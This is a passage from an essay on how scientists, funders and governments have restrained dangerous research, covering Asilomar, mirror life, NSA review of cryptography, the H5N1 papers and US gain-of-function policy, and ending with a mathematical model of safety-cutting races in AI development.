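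- Type 1: making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that their strain does not already have. This also covered plasmids with combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics that do not occur in nature.
- Type 2: linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

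Mertz's plan was a Type 2 experiment. The signers asked colleagues only to weigh "carefully" experiments that joined other animal DNA to plasmids, because animal cells often contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

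Some scientists disliked being told what to do. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal bacteria, wished that the statement had been "presented less pompously". The version in *Nature* was missing a word, and without it the statement seemed to ban work he had been doing for years.

Even so, the moratorium held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says scientists observed it universally. Grace (2015) agrees in *The Asilomar Conference*. The letter included no way to check compliance, so "universally" may be too strong, but some scientists certainly gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop the Type 1 experiments he was doing.

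Unlike Szilard's telegram of 1939, Berg's letter had the Academy's endorsement and the signatures of the people best placed to do the experiments, who asked others to give up no more than they were giving up themselves. They also asked for less than Szilard had. Most of the field could keep working, results were still public, and the promised meeting was only seven months away. There was also no war coming in which a rival's bacteria might decide the outcome.

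### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen them for their expertise. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by warning that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

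A working group on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions, which irritated many listeners. Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The historian of genetics Matthew Cobb reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that Watson heckled the meeting for trying to regulate risks it could not measure. Berg and the other organisers agreed that they could not measure them, but took this as the main reason for caution. Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in much the same way about a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction.

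Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, suggested a way for the work to continue. Laboratories already had physical containment, such as hoods and sealed rooms, which fails if somebody makes a mistake. Brenner argued for adding biological containment, using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of scientists who worked on a bacterial virus stayed up that night and had designed a safer version of it by morning.

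The working group on animal viruses at first thought the National Cancer Institute's existing precautions were enough for most experiments. Lewis, the only dissenter, wrote a minority report asking that such experiments wait until safer carriers for the DNA were available. A day later the whole group signed a revised report that endorsed both kinds of containment.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on having a say. Fifty years later, he recalled the lawyers' warning that if scientists did not take the lead in being careful, "there would be others who would step in" (Michigan Public, 2025), and that these people would know and care less about the field. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how an injured person might sue, either for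 negligence or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He added that the secretary of labor might have the final word on their research. In Fredrickson's account, the lawyers made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun.

The organising committee spent the night writing a statement, and Berg had until noon the next day to get it approved. He preferred not to hold votes, but Brenner called for one on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Almost everyone voted in favour. The details were harder to agree on, and one man shouted that the committee had prostituted his working group's report. After the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Four or five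 people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) based the published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they defined four levels of containment.

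| Risk | Expected hazard | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | New kind of organism, but unlikely to spread differently, cause much more disease or resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing strains, until safer ones are available |
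| Moderate | Significant potential for disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure lower than outside | Strains with a clearly impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only the minimal level of containment. Most DNA from frogs or insects could go into the safest available bacteria at the low level. DNA from mammals and birds needed the moderate level, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. For the time being, the organisers ruled out cloning toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a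 harmful product.

Aidinoff and Kaiser call the outcome a temporary extension of the moratorium, although Berg and his co-authors wrote that most of the work should proceed. The accounts differ partly because the moderate level required weakened bacteria that scientists were still developing, so many experiments with tumour-virus DNA had to wait even after the pause officially ended.

### How the rules gained force

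The provisional statement had no legal authority. It offered individual scientists a guide to follow until national bodies produced their own codes. In the United States, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time one day later, on 28 February, and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. The NIH issued the full guidelines in June 1976. NIH grants paid for much of American molecular biology, so researchers who ignored the rules now risked losing their research funding.

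A company without NIH grants risked nothing by ignoring the guidelines. Grace reports that researchers outside the NIH's reach followed them voluntarily, but a growing number had a commercial reason not to. In 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech to make drugs with engineered bacteria. Universities also had reasons to hurry. Yi cites a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. Congress debated bills to regulate the research but never passed one.

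On the evening the government announced its guidelines for recombinant DNA research, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the subject. Harvard and MIT both planned to do the research in the city, in ordinary buildings near people's homes. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and the researchers knew that the city council might ban the work completely if the board could not produce acceptable rules. The board held open meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Scientists explained their plans to residents at some meetings, and supporters of competing safety rules debated at others.

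The board accepted the research but asked for more than the NIH did, including a five-member city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council unanimously adopted an ordinance along these lines in February 1977. As a local law, it applied to research in the city regardless of who funded it. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other cities held similar debates.

Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the ordinance helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry by giving companies clear rules and winning the public's trust. Nearby Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies in any case. But the ordinance did not drive the industry away, although many scientists had feared that regulation would.

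The federal rules loosened as evidence of low risk came in. K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, has lived in laboratories since the 1920s. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, experts concluded that there was no serious risk of it turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on research. Berg and his co-authors had written that standards should be stricter at the beginning and change as scientists learned more about the risks.

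Some of the reassuring evidence was available sooner. Anderson and a colleague had told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to think about it. Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge the conference by the absence of the feared accidents, since the people there could not have known they would never happen. That seems right, although involving more experts on infectious disease might have produced the answer before 1977.

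### Hero story or cautionary tale?

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, and they can make a strong case. The scientists noticed a possible danger before it had hurt anyone. They stopped work in one of the most competitive fields in science and debated the danger in front of reporters. Within eight months of the letter, they had written rules that a funding agency could enforce and that left room for the research that led to engineered insulin. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that the protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced regulation worldwide.

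Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, thinks this is the wrong lesson. In a 2025 article in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argued that the meeting's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect the public to trust them. He wrote that this model may protect scientists' autonomy for a time but ends in distrust.

The critics' best evidence is that the organisers kept military uses of the technique and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in *spineless again* by the campaign group Biosafety Now, maintains that they had to, because the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. In an open letter handed out at the meeting, the activist group Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate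 the field alone, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

The new convention against biological weapons made the subject seem less urgent. But Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. A debate about weapons at the meeting would hardly have stopped them, but it might have made other biologists less confident that their work had only peaceful uses.

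The silence about money is harder to excuse. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique Cohen and Boyer developed. Berg knew before the conference and, according to Cobb, was horrified, but the other participants did not hear about it there. Cobb thinks that if they had, the whole effort would have looked like a way of getting rich. Stanford later argued that a patent would help it control the technology safely, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

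Many participants also preferred their own rules to a law. Cobb believes that they accepted restrictions mainly because they expected the federal government to impose harsher ones otherwise. Self-regulation worked at Asilomar partly because of this expectation, and without the lawyers' warning there might have been no agreement at all.

The criticism that best fits what happened next comes from Aidinoff and Kaiser, who regard Asilomar as one small part of a longer process that also involved officials, doctors and residents. The scientists were better at writing technical rules than at deciding who should have to obey them. After months of listening to scientists, the Cambridge board let the research go ahead and kept the idea of containment, but it added inspection and gave people living near the laboratories a say.

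### Mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 had to decide how much of this to copy. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror cell would do the reverse. Immune defences and the viruses that kill bacteria both depend on the shape of a cell's molecules, so the scientists feared that neither would stop a mirror bacterium.

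Like Berg's group, the 38 scientists behind the warning tried to keep their limits narrow. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked for a halt to research and funding aimed at mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, and thought most research on synthetic cells should continue.

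Adamala and colleagues rejected the solution that had worked in 1975. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as Brenner wanted strains that would die outside the laboratory. But evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, they argued. Someone else could also remove it fairly easily once a contained mirror bacterium existed.

Scientists also could not start with strict rules for creating mirror life and relax them as they gained experience. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Researchers can still learn some things safely, for example by testing how the immune system reacts to single mirror molecules.

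In other ways restraint is easier than it was in 1974. Scientists expected recombinant DNA to yield new medicines and answer basic questions in genetics, whereas a mirror bacterium would have few foreseeable uses, since chemists can make mirror molecules without one. There is also more time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), also from RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

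Mirror life was on the agenda when about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists Rice and Stanford universities among the organisers. In response to criticisms of the 1975 meeting, the organisers invited social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and researchers from China and the Global South, and put biological weapons on the programme. But Cobb, who attended, heard little discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had raised the subject, and no debate about engineering human embryos.

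The meeting was too broad to end with a single vote. The participants drafted nearly thirty statements and published the 27 that at least a tenth of them, about thirty people, were willing to support. They called these "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. Several dealt with specific dangers, including mirror life and biological weapons, while others called for community-owned laboratories or a different kind of economy. Cobb thinks the summit inevitably fell short of its ambitions, whereas the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that a show of hands could settle. The narrow agenda that critics of the 1975 meeting object to is part of what made agreement possible. The NIH was also waiting to adopt that meeting's conclusions, while the entreaties were requests to any funders, governments and scientists who might listen.

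Researchers have largely accepted the warning. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who co-wrote it, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. But Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. In hindsight, a laboratory that ignored the 1974 moratorium would probably have done no harm, but if the warning about mirror life is right, a single laboratory that ignored it would be enough to cause the harm it describes.

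Funders' intentions are less clear, and none of the proposals yet has the kind of backing that the NIH gave the Asilomar rules. Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), which relays an August 2026 RAND study, describes a gap between recognising mirror biology as a governance problem and making a concerted effort to govern it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations for preventing mirror life while allowing useful research on mirror molecules.

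Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Unlike Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, the promise would not depend on a nuclear deterrent, because a mirror organism would threaten the country that made it as much as any other.

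## What can funders and outside advisers do about dangerous research?

At Asilomar, biologists set limits on experiments that most of them had not yet done. Funders and advisers often hear about dangerous research later, sometimes when the paper is already with a journal. This happened to American intelligence officials with academic cryptography in 1977 and to a government advisory board with bird flu research in 2011.

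### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, the most advanced cryptography was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which would let strangers exchange secret messages. Older ciphers require both sides to share a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it.

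In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. It then received a letter warning that the talks might violate the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, Meyer also cited laws on atomic secrets and classified information. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back the presenters legally. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted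 on his own.

The government had more power over patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his new encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

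Funding gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, paid for some of the academic work in the field. In May 1977 an NSF official agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, on condition that the NSA give reasons for any objection. In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, the first practical public-key system. He wrote that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) points out that paying for all such research would have let the NSA review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies would keep funding cryptography research.

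The NSF gave Adleman his grant that December on the new condition that he report any result that might need classifying and hold it back for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his grant nine months after Adleman, once MIT and the NSF had agreed on different wording. The condition relied on researchers to recognise sensitive results themselves, a weakness that Breit's committee had avoided in 1940 by working through editors.

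### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Early in 1979 Inman argued his case in a public speech, which was unusual for an NSA director. The agency feared that open research would give foreign governments codes it could not break and alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also worried about American codes, because some equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War. But American companies increasingly needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so secrecy could harm national security too.

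Inman first wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's own history calls his bill "dead on arrival", according to a Stanford Magazine passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2014), *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s*. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a study group at the NSA's request. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the agency hoped the group would recommend legal restraints.

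The group had nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They had not asked for the security clearances that might have let them find out. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Under the procedure they recommended in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the director of the NSA. Authors and journals would remain free to ignore the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, warned that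 a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, a sizable number for a field that published fewer than a hundred a year. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases were resolved. The agency may have objected to only two because most of the research was harmless, but authors with sensitive papers may also have chosen not to submit them, and the agency may have objected sparingly because it could not enforce its wishes.

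The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through the review, and it disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals were already considering. The papers on public keys and RSA that had ended its near-monopoly had appeared before the review began.

Davida's fear did not come true. The National Research Council found the system still in effect in 1996, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to academic research. But the system mattered less as more companies and foreign researchers took up the subject. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of Hellman's students in 1977. Somebody with a copy passed it to a programmer, who posted it online. By then the agency's main source of influence was its say over export licences for encryption products.

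Inman later thought he should have worried less. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes an interview in which he said he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

In January 1982 Inman suggested similar reviews for other sensitive fields. Wallerstein argues that they would be harder to run in other fields because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another; one agency both understood the subject and used it; and papers that caused problems were rare.

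### The ferret experiments

Research on dangerous viruses had none of these advantages. Many laboratories in many countries did it, and no single agency had both the expertise and the responsibility. By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, wanted to know whether it could come to spread easily. Each made a virus that carried H5N1's surface protein and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped the results would show health officials which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

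Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. When the two groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the US government referred them to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before, and its advice was not binding. The journals were willing to consider leaving out these details if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them.

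No such arrangement existed. Setting one up would have required deciding who qualified in dozens of countries and how to stop recipients from passing on the details, and American freedom-of-information and export laws were obstacles. Several people outside the two laboratories had already read the manuscripts.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a sixty-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. The halt lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In 1974, Berg's group had put off experiments they considered too uncertain to do, but the flu researchers had finished theirs and were pausing the follow-up, so if a laboratory accident was the main danger, they had already run that risk. They said they wanted to use the pause to explain the benefits of the research.

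In February a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu experts favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March, heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka, and read revised manuscripts. It then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Its main reasons were that the revised papers did not seem to offer information that anyone could immediately misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries monitor the virus. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, contrary to the impression left by earlier reports.

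Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. The new information answered part of the board's original worry. But it probably mattered as much that there was no way to share the details selectively, because the board then had to choose between full publication and no publication, and it had never asked for the papers to be withheld entirely. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

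### From a pause to a ban

On the day the board began its March meeting, the government issued a policy that moved the review to an earlier stage. Agencies had to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on fifteen listed pathogens and toxins. In February 2013 the government released further rules, including one for H5N1 grants.

The next limit followed accidents rather than a paper. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in their laboratory storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, often called gain-of-function research. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily.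 The pause affected about twenty projects, but the NIH later let several continue.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department began reviewing such proposals before the NIH funded them. The department saw only the handful of projects that the NIH referred to it. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, critics asked why the department had never reviewed a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. The NIH answered that the work fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people.

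Partly because of Wuhan, the White House replaced the rules in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says the new policy covered more experiments, though fewer than officials had first proposed. Research that might produce a pathogen with pandemic potential needed approval from a department-level committee, and universities had to report on it twice a year, according to COGR, an association of research universities. Both sides of the old argument were fairly pleased. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus, although he thought the government would tell the public too little about what it reviewed (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

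The policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an order to replace it and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended support everywhere else.

The replacement came fourteen months later, in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The seven outcomes are almost word for word those from 2012, but the new policy drops the list of pathogens and replaces review with a ban. It also covers mirror organisms.

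Work that might have one of the seven outcomes needs a plan to prevent that outcome and a recommendation from a new independent body. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, and it may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the work the agency had flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency wrote its guidance and the government set up the review body. NIH gave the deadline for the guidance as 120 days, which ran out in mid-November 2026, but the policy's opening section allows departments 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. In both 2014 and 2025, officials stopped the research before writing the rules that would let it resume, and the rules took far longer than researchers had expected.

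### Vague definitions

Researchers objected in 2025 that the order was so broad it would stop experiments that were not very risky. Some of the suspended projects supported their objection. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Others studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. All 40 were still on hold in September 2026.

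Such cases can easily arise under this definition. Microbiologists routinely grow drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn how a drug fails, and "conferring resistance" is one of the seven outcomes. The work is then forbidden only if it could seriously harm society. The policy's example of such harm is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which seems unlikely with tuberculosis. But a scientist has to make that judgement in writing before applying for a grant, with five years' funding at stake, and may well choose another project.

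The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argued that shutting down such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had largely welcomed the 2024 rules, told *Science* she thought the new ones were meant to chill all research on infectious disease. In the same report, excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, who like Gronvall does not reflexively oppose regulation, said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

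Part of the government's reply is in the policy itself, which allows research on medical countermeasures, sends doubtful cases to review instead of banning them, and does not cover results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. NIH's director said in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the banned work could significantly endanger American lives.

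There is also a good argument for a broad definition. A list of pathogens tells scientists in advance whether a rule applies to them, but it cannot include a virus nobody has made yet, and the narrow 2017 definition left out the Wuhan grant. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, similarly told the Senate that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom keeps up with science (Wolinetz 2024). This argument answers the complaint only if the reviewers are quick and publish enough of their decisions for scientists to learn what the definition covers. The policy requires an annual public report, but the ban reached the tuberculosis researchers before the reviewers did.

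### Comparing the four levers

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Once the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | People and institutions that want the funder's money | Companies, private laboratories and other countries' programmes | The funder can punish, but the result exists |
| Advice without legal force | Anyone willing to listen, in any country | Anyone who disagrees or does not see that the advice applies | Advisers can influence only what authors publish |
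| Journal editors | Authors who want credit, whoever paid for the work | Secret and commercial research, and authors who post their papers online | Editors usually see the work for the first time, after colleagues have |
| Export law | Everyone in the country, whoever paid | People abroad and, in many cases, basic research | Officials can delay a paper, but a court may call it censorship |

Advice is quick, and scientists accept it more readily than orders. It worked reasonably well for cryptography because the advisers asked for little, but the biosecurity board asked for more and had no way to bring it about. Karmella Haynes, who later served on the board, agreed that a policy covering everyone would be ideal but said that enforcing one was "beyond our charge", according to a report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

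Journals, like advisers, can influence a privately funded scientist in another country without any government's help, and they can also refuse to publish the paper. But they act last, after the research is done, so a rejected paper may just go to another journal. Under the 2026 policy, editors "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts, but the decision is left to them.

Export law carries penalties and applies no matter who paid for the research. The National Research Council explains that American rules cover technical data as well as goods, so officials have applied them even to open meetings inside the United States, where foreigners might be listening. That was the basis of Meyer's letter. In 1978, however, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms-export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing would be unconstitutional.

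In the bird flu case, the Dutch government used export law, telling Fouchier he needed a licence to send his paper to *Science* in Washington. He argued that his work was exempt as basic research, but he applied for the licence under protest and got it in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013, and an appeal court set the ruling aside two years later without deciding whether the exemption applied.

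Information that is already public is hard to suppress, even with a much stronger law. In 1979 a court used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

Grant conditions are the only one of these levers that regularly apply before an experiment begins, so they are the most useful against accidents. But they don't cover research paid for with other money, a gap that Genentech exposed in the 1970s. In 2022 Boston University combined two strains of the Covid virus, and when NIH officials asked why it had not consulted them, it replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2026 policy closes part of this gap by requiring any institution that takes federal life-science money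 to check all its research and report risky work to its main federal funder, no matter who paid for it. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and the government acknowledges that stopping them would take a new law. The ban also mostly excludes purely computational design of new organisms.

Funders can also attach conditions to what researchers buy. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that governments control physical things far more easily than knowledge. A biologist who wants to rebuild a virus from its published sequence usually still has to order DNA. An NIH notice of November 2026, listed in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, requires researchers with federal money, starting in July 2027, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. Buyers without federal money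 can still use other suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close this gap with existing legislative text.

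## How do time pressure and competition turn development into a race?

In a race, each party speeds up, and may cut precautions, for fear that another will get there first. A biologist who has to buy DNA from an approved supplier loses little if a colleague elsewhere does not, but a company or an army that slows down for safety can lose much more if its rival keeps going. Two companies might each be willing to test a product for six months if the other did too, yet both release it after one month because neither can be sure the other will wait. Physicists competing for credit in 1939 faced a mild version of this problem.

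A developer can be tempted to cut corners even when it is certain that its rival is being careful, because a careful rival is easier to beat. So a promise of caution may not remove the temptation, even if both sides believe it.

### A model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this race with a small mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

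A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by going below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* − *se*. The trailing team therefore gains by undercutting whenever *se* is greater than *d*, or equivalently when *s* is above *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the other team a reason to undercut, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is above 1.

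With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. To win, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. It values a rival's success at half its own, so a 0.2 chance of succeeding itself is worth the same to it as a 0.4 chance of the rival succeeding. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. The trailing team loses in both cases, so its competing only makes the winner more careless.

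If the teams are perfectly matched, *d* is 0 and safety also falls to 0, however mild the enmity. Each could win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until no precautions are left. Trust alone would not prevent this, because each would gain by cutting precautions slightly even if it knew the other would not. They would need a binding agreement or a reason to stop being rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share discoveries, agree on common aims and merge into joint projects.

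### More teams and more information

To compare different kinds of race, Armstrong and colleagues let chance decide each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum they call μ. When μ is low, skill matters little and a team can win by taking risks. With μ at 2, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice as much as anyone could gain by dropping every precaution. For that value and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

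| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. Here the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

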